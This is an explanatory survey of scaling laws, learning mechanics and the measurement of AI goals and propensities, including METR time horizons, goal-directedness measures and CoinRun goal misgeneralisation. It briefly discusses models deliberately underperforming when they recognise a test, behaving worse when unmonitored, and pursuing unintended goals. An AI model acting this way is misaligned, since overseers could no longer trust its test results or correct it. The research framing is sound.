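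### Scaling laws

A scaling law relates a model's loss to the model's size, its training data and the computation spent on it. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, with up to about 16 billion weights, and fitted this formula:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The table applies the formula to two real DeepMind models and one hypothetical model.

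| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Imaginary model | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

Training Gopher and Chinchilla took roughly the same amount of computation, which is proportional to N × D. DeepMind built Gopher first. The experiments implied that a smaller model trained on more text would perform better, so the researchers trained Chinchilla. It was over four times as large as any model in the experiments, and it outperformed Gopher as predicted. In 2023, OpenAI reported a longer extrapolation, having accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation.

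These impressive predictions come from a fitted curve, and Simon and colleagues say that no theory can yet reliably derive its exponents from the data and the design of the network. In the terms used for physics, a scaling law is a closure with a domain of calibration, like the straight line for copper. The choice of fit matters more the further the curve is extrapolated. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered most of DeepMind's data from a published graph and refitted the same kind of formula. For a model with 1 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, the losses predicted by the two fits differ by about 0.01. For the imaginary model in the table they differ by 0.07, and the original prediction of 1.81 is slightly below 1.82, the lowest loss the new fit allows for any model.

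The formula also assumes that no training text is repeated. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that repeating the same text up to about four times works nearly as well as adding new text, but that further repetition eventually brings no benefit. The formula would therefore not cover a developer who ran out of new text, even if the model were no larger than before.

Similar formulas cover the mixture of training data. *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey by Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), describes laws that researchers fit to small models and then use to predict the loss of a large model trained on a mixture of sources that nobody has tried. Gan, Ren and colleagues nevertheless call the theoretical understanding of large language models "disproportionately nascent".

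### Tuning a small network for a large one

Before training starts, developers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the step size, usually called the learning rate. A learning rate that is too small wastes computation, and one that is too large can make training fail. Trying many values on a large model would be too expensive, but the best value for a small model is usually wrong for a large one.

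A unit in a neural network multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Common training programs move every weight by roughly the same amount, η, at each step. If the inputs have a size of about 1, each weight's change shifts the output by about η. These shifts can all go in the same direction, so the output can change by about nη. With η at 0.001, the output can change by about 0.26 in a unit with 256 inputs and by about 8 in a unit with 8,192 inputs. To keep the change in the larger unit the same as in the smaller one, the developer has to divide η by 32.

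Different layers need different corrections. In 2021 Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out the corrections that let every layer keep learning features while the output stays bounded as the width goes to infinity. With their recipe, the maximal update parameterisation (µP), the best learning rate stays nearly constant as the network gets wider. In 2022 Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million weights and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7 percent as much compute as the training.

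This is the closest that AI research has come to a wind tunnel, and Simon and colleagues compare work on hyperparameters to the Reynolds number. However, µP carries over only the training settings and does not make the small network's abilities or goals match the large one's. The theory strictly covers only infinite width, and it does not fully explain why the transfer works so well at practical widths. One likely reason is that the few statistics that determine the best settings stop changing at moderate widths.

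### Conserved quantities in training

Training can also have conserved quantities that come from symmetries, as in Noether's theorem. The smallest deep linear network, for example, multiplies its input x by a weight b and then by a weight a, so its output is abx. This network has a continuous symmetry, because multiplying a by any positive number and dividing b by the same number leaves the output unchanged.

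Suppose the correct output is 3x. For an input of 1, the loss can be ½(3 − ab)². If the steps of gradient descent are infinitely small, the weights change at the rates

da/dt = (3 − ab) × b

db/dt = (3 − ab) × a

Both a² and b² then change at the rate 2ab(3 − ab), so a² − b² stays constant throughout training.

The conserved quantity lets us calculate the final weights without following the training. If training starts at a = 2 and b = 0.5, a² − b² is 3.75. Training ends when ab = 3, and among the infinitely many pairs of positive weights with that product, only a = 2.33 and b = 1.29 keep a² − b² at 3.75. If both weights start at 1, they both end at 1.73. But both trained networks multiply their input by 3, so they behave identically even though their conserved quantities differ.

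Real training takes finite steps, so a² − b² is only approximately conserved. In this example, each step multiplies it by 1 − η²(3 − ab)². With a step size of 0.1, the first step reduces it by 4 percent, and later steps reduce it by less as the error shrinks.

Larger networks have similar symmetries. For example, a language model computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Kunin and others have used such symmetries to find conserved quantities in the kinds of networks people use.

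These laws are related to Noether's theorem, but they support much weaker predictions than conservation of energy does, because a² − b² is conserved only for certain network designs under idealised training.

### From loss to behaviour

Simon and colleagues accept that their theory mainly concerns training, weights and averages such as the loss. They add that most large-scale statistics of a network follow no simple general law, or do not seem to until someone plots them against the right quantity. They compare learning mechanics to physics, and mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the mechanisms inside trained networks, to biology. They assign a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology, which they place farthest from learning mechanics. When Imbue, the AI company where Simon works, announced the paper, it acknowledged that no unified framework yet predicts the behaviour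 of trained networks from first principles.

Developers therefore have to infer what they care about from the predicted loss, and those inferences are less reliable than the loss prediction itself. Chinchilla's predicted loss was only 0.06 lower than Gopher's, but it scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60 percent. The scaling law doesn't predict how much a given fall in loss will raise an exam score.

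The way a test is scored can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right 80 percent of the time, independently, it gets 0.8¹⁰, or 11 percent, of answers right. At 90 percent per token it gets 35 percent, and at 98 percent it gets 82 percent. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that this kind of scoring explains why many abilities seem to appear abruptly in large models.

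Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict for a different reason, which Schaeffer and colleagues examined in 2024. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 30 percent and the most likely wrong option 35 percent. Further training raises the right option to 40 percent. The model now answers correctly if that wrong option has fallen to 30 percent, but not if it has risen to 45 percent. Researchers therefore can't predict the score from the right option's probability alone. They also need the probabilities of particular wrong options, which no scaling law for average loss predicts.

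Researchers have successfully predicted some of the test scores of AI models. In 2024 Meta predicted the score of its largest Llama 3 model on a set of science questions. It fitted one curve to predict the probability of the correct answers from the amount of computation, and another to convert that probability into a score. The prediction extrapolated over a 10,000-fold increase in computation and was only slightly too low. That year Yangjun Ruan and colleagues used about 100 public models to show that results on simple tests can predict results on some more complex ones, including tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

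These successes may not be typical. When Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reviewed a collection of tasks in 2025, performance followed a simple scaling trend in only 39 percent of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. Trends can also reverse. One test asked models to judge whether a bet had been sensible, regardless of its outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse, but GPT-4 answered nearly every question correctly.

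Propensities are even harder to predict, because they depend on post-training as well as size. In 2021 Stephanie Lin and colleagues asked language models questions that many people answer with popular misconceptions, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. The next year OpenAI reported that training on human feedback had roughly doubled the share of truthful and informative answers from GPT-3. A curve fitted to the 2021 results would have predicted that larger models would be even less truthful.

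Average loss also carries almost no information about rare behaviour. Suppose a model behaves differently on one token in a million, and this raises the loss on that token from 2 to 12. The average loss rises by 0.00001, a thousandth of the difference between the two fits for a small model. A scaling law could therefore predict average loss almost perfectly without predicting the change in behaviour.

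### A trend without a law

The best-known forecasts of AI capability use a measure from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time human experts typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to the results. The curve has the form

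chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a human needs, h is the time horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 5 hours and k at 0.86, for example, a model succeeds at 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of 25-hour tasks.

METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks. The doubling time depends heavily on which years go into the fit. The last column of the table extends each trend by two years from 320 minutes, METR's January figure for Claude Opus 4.5.

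| Years in the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 (2025 estimate) | 207 days | 3.4 times | 61 hours |
| Since 2023 (2026 estimate) | 131 days | 7 times | 250 hours |
| Since 2024 (2026 estimate) | 89 days | 17 times | 1,600 hours |

The forecasts range from a week and a half to about nine months of work, at 40 hours a week. The new tasks are not the main reason for the difference, because the full series since 2019 still gave 196 days on them. The data do not show which curve to extend, as with the straight line and the parabola for the planets. No theory derives the time horizon from a model's size, data or computation, so nobody can calculate when the growth should speed up or slow down.

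Later results have not settled the question. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical method, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Both estimates are above the steepest trend in the table, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Other estimates from May and June, including one from the UK AI Security Institute, put the doubling time at about four months, or roughly eightfold growth a year.

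The trend also covers only some kinds of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that the tasks all involve software engineering or research, and that AI systems' abilities vary greatly between kinds of task. The time horizon also measures capability, so a longer one means that a model can complete longer tasks, not that it will use that ability as its developers intend.

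### Doubts about a theory of deep learning

Many researchers expect little from deep learning theory. *Quick Paper Review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that learning mechanics has mostly explained facts that were already known. The reviewer considers µP the main exception, but says engineers could have found such rules by trial and error or from a toy model. The reviewer also sees no hope that learning mechanics will reveal the algorithm inside any particular network, which an auditor would need to know. A few days later, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, the reviewer partly relented after learning that µP grew out of years of earlier theory and that experiments had confirmed some of that theory's predictions. The reviewer still doubts that µP matters much for safety.

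Other critics think researchers need a theory of data. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that an image network can learn random labels for its training pictures. It does no better than chance on new pictures after this training, but the same network does well on them if it trains on the true labels. Any explanation of its success therefore has to cover the data as well as the network. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of data is needed too. *thoughts on learning mechanics*, a favourable reply from a researcher in the field, says there is no satisfying theory of data yet. It suggests predicting the exponents of scaling laws as a test, because each exponent depends on the data, the network's design and the training method. *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'* proposes starting instead from something like singular learning theory, a different mathematical approach.

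Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, goes further and argues that a usable theory of a large neural network is impossible. He imagines a program that multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. If it passes 120 tests, we know only that those 120 answers are right. People trust a pocket calculator because it follows a rule that covers every pair of numbers. Worden thinks a neural network is like the table. Its exact theory would be a list of billions of weights that we could use only by running the network, so we could infer nothing about one case from success on another.

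This argument is too strong, because it would also rule out the known simple laws for a gas, whose exact description would list every molecule, and for the loss of a language model. Networks also do not always resemble tables. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a small network that had learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. It had trained on only 30 percent of the possible sums but got the others right. They found that it added by combining rotations, a method that works for any pair of numbers. Nobody has yet explained a large language model this completely.

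Worden has a stronger case about guarantees. Simon and colleagues aim to predict average behaviour accurately, not to limit the worst case, but in the critical regime one rare failure could matter more than the average. Worden proposes enclosing the network in a guardrail that engineers can prove safe whatever the network does. By his own account, the guardrail would have to predict how an AI's actions affect people and societies as well as physical objects, and those effects are much harder to predict than the loss.

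## Measuring the goals and dispositions of AI systems

Researchers can extrapolate a language model's loss partly because they can measure it. Two laboratories that compute the loss of the same model on the same text get the same number. But researchers have no agreed way to measure how honest a model is or how strongly it pursues a goal. Without such measures, they cannot establish a law that relates these properties to anything else, just as an engineer who could not measure stress or strain could not use Hooke's law.

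Scientists can measure something before they have a theory of it. People used thermometers for more than two centuries before physicists understood heat, and *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang, describes how they did it.

### Temperature before the theory of heat

An operational definition defines a quantity by the procedure that measures it. The simplest operational definition of temperature is the reading on a particular thermometer, but thermometers filled with different liquids give different readings in the same conditions. Suppose a maker marks the liquid's level as 0 when the thermometer is in freezing water and 100 when it is in boiling water, then divides the space between into equal parts. When a mercury thermometer made this way reads 50, one filled with water reads about 28. The level in the water thermometer falls at first, because water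 contracts as it warms from freezing to about 4 °C.

An experimenter would already need to know the temperature to find out which liquid expands evenly with it. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. The fixed points were uncertain too. Eighteenth-century experimenters found that the temperature of boiling water depends on the vessel and on how vigorously the water boils. The temperature of the steam above the water was much steadier, so they began to use steam instead. Their thermometers were imperfect, but good enough to detect the variation in the boiling point and help correct for it.

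In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to compare types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by several degrees at high temperatures, because the glass expands as well as the mercury. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air at different densities. This gave him a reason to prefer air to mercury, though it did not prove that air expands evenly.

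William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had worked in Regnault's laboratory and used his measurements of steam. In 1848 Thomson proposed a definition of temperature that came from the theory of heat engines and did not depend on any particular substance. He replaced it with a second definition in 1854, and his experiments with James Joule showed that air thermometers closely matched the new scale. The measurements had helped to produce the theory, which then explained why some thermometers were better than others.

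### Dispositions as functions of context

AI evaluation is still at the stage of early thermometry, according to Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*. They argue that capabilities and propensities are dispositions, like fragility. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever breaks it, because it would break if something struck it hard enough. They write a disposition as

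p(v | π, θ)

A disposition can be described as the probability of a behaviour v, given the features π of the context and the properties θ of the system. To measure fragility, an experimenter takes one kind of glass, varies the force of the blow and records how often the glass breaks. A capability depends on features that make a task harder, such as the number of steps in a calculation. A propensity depends on features that change the incentive to do something. For example, a model may be more likely to give forbidden advice if the user offers a moral justification or if nobody seems to be monitoring the conversation.

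Scientists have theories about which features affect physical dispositions. A chemist who measures how readily sugar dissolves knows to control the temperature of the water, the surface area of the sugar and the time allowed, and can ignore the colour of the cup. Researchers have no mature theory of this kind for AI. They do not know which features of a mathematical problem make it hard for a language model, or which cues make deception more likely.

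Voudouris and colleagues argue that the usual tests do not measure dispositions. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, and developers normally report the share a model answers correctly. The table uses two imaginary models and two lengths of problem to show what such a score can leave out.

| Model | Two-step problems solved | Ten-step problems solved | Score if half the problems are short | Score if nine in ten are short |
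|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 50% | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| B | 100% | 25% | 62.5% | 92.5% |

The models look identical on the first benchmark, but B looks much better on the second, although neither model has changed. A user cannot tell from either score which model to trust with a ten-step problem.

Voudouris and colleagues compare such scores to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea with eight objects, including tubes of unknown liquids, each with one mark, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. If five of the eight respond to the heat, the tea's temperature is "62.5 percent". Hotter tea would usually score higher, but the number depends on the choice of objects, and nobody could extend the scale to molten iron.

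Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, has a similar weakness. A successful attempt shows that the behaviour is possible in at least one situation, but not whether it would occur often or only under contrived pressure. Such a result may be enough to help developers find and fix faults, and Voudouris and colleagues accept that red-teaming is useful for this purpose, but it is not enough to predict what the model will do in other situations.

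It is also often unclear which system a test describes. A model with filters around it behaves differently from the model alone, just as a glass in a padded box is harder to break than a bare one. Some tests measure how much an AI system helps people with a dangerous task, so their results also depend on the people. Voudouris and colleagues cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks, nearly half of which were meant to measure something whose definition was disputed or missing. Their last objection is that neither benchmarks nor red-teaming can test the conditions that matter most, because benchmarks require answers that humans can check and red-teaming requires behaviour that is safe to provoke.

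More elaborate statistics do not solve the problem by themselves. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, gives each system an ability θ and each question a difficulty b:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − θ))

Researchers usually estimate a system's ability and a question's difficulty from the same table of right and wrong answers. A question then counts as difficult because systems fail it, which doesn't explain why they fail, and adding stronger systems to the table can change the scores of all the others. METR's time horizon avoids this circularity because it measures a task's difficulty by how long human experts take to complete it. This makes it more like a thermometer, although the tasks that take people longest are not always the hardest for models.

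Voudouris and colleagues want researchers to specify the system, propose which features of the context matter, measure those features independently of the system's performance, and then vary them. When a behaviour is too dangerous to test, they suggest testing the system on harmless tasks that share the relevant features and extrapolating from the results. They compare this to estimating the strength of a material without pulling it until it fails.

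The comparison makes the proposal look easier than it is, because engineers avoid breaking the bridge but normally pull samples of steel until they break. They can rely on these tests because steel responds to a given stress in the same way in a sample as in a bridge. AI researchers would have to show that an incentive has the same effect in a harmless task as in the critical regime. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that the main scientific challenge is finding features that harmless and dangerous tasks share.

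### A scale for propensities

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, tried to build such scales for four propensities: risk aversion, extraversion, a readiness to answer without knowing, and an artificial preference for red over blue. (José Hernández-Orallo worked on both papers.) Each scale runs from −3 to 3. More capability normally helps with a task, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak for it.

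One example asks a model to choose between $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. The average payouts are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. An overcautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500. Success therefore requires a risk aversion θ within a band, whose lower and upper limits are l and u:

chance of success = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

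Here σ(x) is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), a determines how sharply the chance of success falls at the limits, and A scales that chance to 100 percent in the middle of the band. The band for this question runs from −3 to 1. With a at 1.65, a model at −1 always succeeds, one at either limit succeeds about 54 percent of the time, and one at 3 about 4 percent.

The researchers wrote about 250 easy questions for each propensity, so that failures would reflect the propensity and not a lack of ability. A language model, GPT-4.1, placed the band for each question using written descriptions of the levels. The researchers then gave 12 models instructions that pushed them towards each of seven levels. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the correlation between the instructed level and the measured one was at least 0.9. It was much lower for some models on extraversion, and only 0.12 for one. A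 measure of a propensity should at least rise when the propensity is increased, and most of these scales pass that test, but it is a fairly easy one because the instructions told the models which way to shift their behaviour.

Prediction on other tasks is a harder test. For each model, the researchers trained a program to predict which questions the model would answer correctly. The program used ratings of how much each question demands of 18 capabilities, and the researchers checked whether adding ratings for propensities improved its predictions. They scored the program by how often it ranked a question the model got right above one the model got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5.

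The first test used 360 questions, half of which could not be answered from the text supplied. Adding the rating for answering without knowing raised the average score from about 0.68 to 0.69. The second test used six existing collections of questions, training the program on five and testing it on the sixth. The propensity ratings raised the score by 0.019 on average and helped for 10 of the 12 models, which would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.007). With that gain, the program put about two more pairs in every hundred in the right order. When the program had trained on questions from all six collections, the gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance.

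The program learned from ratings of the questions and from the model's earlier answers, and did not use the propensity the researchers had measured for the model. The test was therefore narrower than the one described in the paper's summary, in which propensities measured on one benchmark predict behaviour on others. The result shows that the scales provide information about new questions that the capability ratings do not.

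The new questions were also fairly similar to the old ones. They came from civil service, law school and college admission tests, exercises in reasoning about time, and puzzles about liars. Nobody had designed them to reveal a propensity, which makes the result more convincing. But they were all short written problems with known answers. The models could not act in the world and had nothing to gain from giving one answer over another, so the experiment does not show whether a propensity scale would hold in another regime.

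### Goals as predictions

A system's goal links its behaviour across many situations. An observer who knows that a mouse wants cheese can predict that it will turn towards the cheese, whether the cheese is on the left or the right. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a formula.

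They describe a goal by a utility function, which gives every outcome a number that is higher for better outcomes. In their example a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and reaching the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. To predict the mouse's choices, they assume that it favours the cheese to some degree β and is otherwise as random as possible:

chance of heading for the cheese = e^β ÷ (e^β + e^−β)

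Suppose the mouse heads for the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best fit is then β = 0.69, which makes the predicted chance 80 percent too. As with the loss of a language model, the quality of the prediction is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened:

with the goal: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

without the goal: ln 0.5 = −0.69

The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69 and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a mouse moving at random would be just as unlikely to avoid the cheese every time as to head for it every time.

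The score measures evidence. If the 80 percent mouse heads for the cheese in 16 of 20 choices, those choices are about 47 times as probable under an 80 percent preference for the cheese as under random movement.

A system's goal-directedness score depends on which outcomes the researcher considers. If the outcome is the system's own action, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be pointless. A researcher who doesn't consider the outcome that a system relentlessly pursues may find a low score for that system.

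MacDermott and colleagues found another difficulty when they tested the measure on a simulated agent that had to reach a rewarded area of a grid. When they enlarged the area, the agent's score for the true reward fell, because a larger target is easier to hit by luck. The score stayed high if they let the computer search for the goal that best fitted the behaviour. The agent always went to the nearest rewarded squares, so a goal that covered only those squares fitted better than the one the designers had set.

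Two goals can also fit every test equally well but predict opposite behaviour in untested conditions. If the cheese always lies on a yellow tile, "seeks cheese" and "seeks yellow" both score 0.69 for a mouse that always reaches it. Moving the cheese to a blue tile would distinguish the two goals, but more runs with yellow tiles would not, just as more data from the inner planets would not have settled Jupiter's orbital period. MacDermott and colleagues state that their measure applies only to the conditions in which the researcher observes the system.

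### Willingness and ability

A mouse with a poor sense of smell might score badly even if it wanted the cheese very much. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these two explanations. They define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) ÷ (best result within the model's abilities − random result)

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10 percent. For an 8-centimetre block that is 0.8 centimetres, and averaging 16 measurements reduces it to 0.2. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose a model is skilled enough at measuring to reach 17 centimetres but builds a tower of only 16. It has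 beaten the random average by 1 centimetre when it could have beaten it by 2, so its goal-directedness is 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5.

The researchers measured each model's skills by asking it to do each part of the task separately, then simulated the tower it could build if it used those skills fully. Most of the eight models they tested in spring 2025 did worse than their simulated results. The models often took too few measurements when estimating heights was only the first step of a larger task, and prompts urging them to try harder helped only somewhat.

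The calculation assumes that skills measured separately can be combined without loss. If combining them is hard in itself, a lack of ability will be counted as a lack of willingness. Conversely, a model that recognised the test and deliberately underperformed on the separate parts would seem more willing than it is. The approach works best for simple tasks whose parts researchers can list, but few real tasks are like that.

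### Looking for goals inside a network

Researchers can also look for goals in a network's internal numbers. They often use a probe, a small classifier trained to read a particular fact from those numbers. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained probes to tell from the weights which task a network had learned. The probes did no better than guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

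The experiment is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Different weights can produce the same behaviour, as in the two-weight network that multiplied its input by 3, but this mainly shows that raw weights are a poor thing to examine. A network's activity while it works on a problem may be easier to interpret.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined both behaviour and internal activity. They gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B text maps of small mazes and had it move one square at a time towards a goal. About 97 percent of its moves were optimal in mazes 7 squares wide, and 79 percent in mazes 15 squares wide. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference, as one would expect if the model was really trying to reach the goal.

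A small change to the maze did affect the model's behaviour. When the goal was behind a locked door, the model always fetched the key first. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from text about games that keys are worth collecting. The description "seeks the goal square" had predicted the model's behaviour well in earlier mazes, which had no key, but it did not predict these detours.

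The researchers then trained a probe to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. It identified about 70 percent of the squares correctly and usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were optimal on the reconstructed map. This suggests that the model often failed because it misread the maze, not because it had stopped pursuing the goal.

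The figure is hard to interpret without a comparison, because any blurred map would make some wrong moves look right by chance. The model's moves also fit the real maze better overall, with about 87 percent of them optimal there and about 83 percent optimal on the decoded map.

It is also uncertain whether the model uses the map that the probe reads. To test this, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a maze in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probe had read the map had no effect. A probe can read a map accurately even if the map plays no part in the model's choices, but researchers can rely on the probe in new conditions only if it tracks what causes the behaviour.

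### Utilities fitted to choices

Economists infer what people want from what they choose. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues applied this idea to language models. They asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, repeated this for many pairs, and fitted a utility to every outcome. In their formula, each outcome x has an average utility μ and a spread σ:

chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

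Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. Suppose every spread is 1, A's utility is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than C's. The model should then choose A over B 76 percent of the time and A over C 92 percent of the time. The second figure is a prediction, because a researcher can fit the utilities without asking the model to choose between A and C. If the model regularly chose C over A, no set of utilities could describe its choices.

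Mazeika and colleagues found that utility functions fitted more capable models' choices better, and that these models had fewer circular preferences. Some of the fitted values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o appeared to value human lives differently depending on country.

Critics replied that such preferences shift with the wording of the question. A model that has to pick one of two outcomes will appear to have a preference even if it has none, and small details can change which one it picks. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders, which cancels out a habit of picking the first option but not the effects of wording. In 2025, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested whether language models have stable cultural preferences. The results changed with the format of the questions, and a model's preferences on some issues did not predict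 its preferences on others.

Regnault's test for thermometers also applies to questions that measure preferences. Two versions of a question that mean the same thing are like two thermometers of the same type. If they give different utilities, at least one of them is not measuring a stable preference. A good fit within one version does not rule this out, since a mercury thermometer can give consistent readings that disagree with those of another mercury thermometer. Wording could be part of the context that influences what a model does, as it is for people. In that case, researchers would need to know how wording changes the model's choices, as well as its utilities, to predict those choices.

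### Can anyone measure goals objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard think these difficulties cannot be overcome. In their view, a measure of goal-directedness describes only how well a chosen model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. Several of their examples are versions of the mouse and the cheese. If there is no cheese, an observer cannot distinguish a mouse that wants some from one that wanders at random. The same is true if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

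These two cases are less damaging than they seem. A chemist cannot see that sugar is soluble while it sits in a dry jar, but can find out by adding water. Likewise, a researcher can test the mouse by putting the cheese back. MacDermott and colleagues' formula gives a score of zero when the mouse cannot affect the outcome, but they interpret a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as proof that the mouse has none.

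In another example, two mice each have to guess what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become too large to carry out. This is a serious practical problem, but physicists also face calculations they cannot complete, and they do not conclude that the quantities involved are a matter of opinion.

The objection about granularity is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or cheese now but not tomorrow. An experiment can distinguish any two of these, but there are always more candidates. Most of the remaining candidates predict the same behaviour in ordinary conditions, so the ambiguity hardly matters there. It becomes a serious problem in the critical regime, where candidates that fit every test may predict different behaviour and nobody can safely run the experiment that would distinguish them.

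Dennett's intentional stance is the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals to it. Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that anyone who follows Dennett has to give up objective measurement, since he allowed several interpretations of the same system to be equally valid. But Dennett held that the patterns the stance reveals are objective, although an observer has to adopt it to see them. On this view, whether "seeks cheese" predicts a mouse's behaviour better than chance is a fact about the mouse, and two researchers who agree on the outcomes and the setting will calculate the same score. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that such measures may still be useful heuristics if researchers state their assumptions.

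The intentional stance therefore gives a reasonable operational definition of a goal, but only for conditions in which someone has checked its predictions. One of Dennett's examples is a chess-playing computer. Nobody could beat a good chess program by tracing its circuits, but a player can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win. Taken literally, the same assumption also wrongly implies that the program will bribe the referee or stop its opponent from unplugging it.

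No one expects a chess program to try to win by any means other than legal moves, because its programmers know that it considers only those. They can tell from the design where the goal of winning stops predicting the program's behaviour. The developers of a language model did not write its goals, so even if an attributed goal predicts the model's behaviour in every test, they cannot tell from the design where it will stop doing so.

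## Competing theories of what trained networks will want

Developers would need a theory of which goals training produces before they could know where a trained network's apparent goal will stop predicting its behaviour. Researchers have proposed several theories that fit much the same observations of current systems but make different predictions about the critical regime.

### The coin and the right-hand wall

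In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that lead to reward. When they put the coin in random places, the network still ran and jumped skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand wall.

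A network that has learned to reach the coin earns the same reward on every training level as one that has learned to go right. We therefore cannot tell from the rewards which goal a network has learned, just as nobody could tell whether the mouse sought cheese or yellow tiles. Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where a network keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

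A simple success rate can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a network trained in the same way got the coin in 59 percent of levels. A program that ignored the coin and only moved or jumped right got it in 55.5 percent, because the coin was often in its path.

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in mazes. They trained one network to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape. They rewarded another network for opening chests with keys, and trained it in mazes where keys were scarce. In mazes with plenty of keys, it routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, much as GPT-OSS-20B fetched a key for a door that no longer existed.

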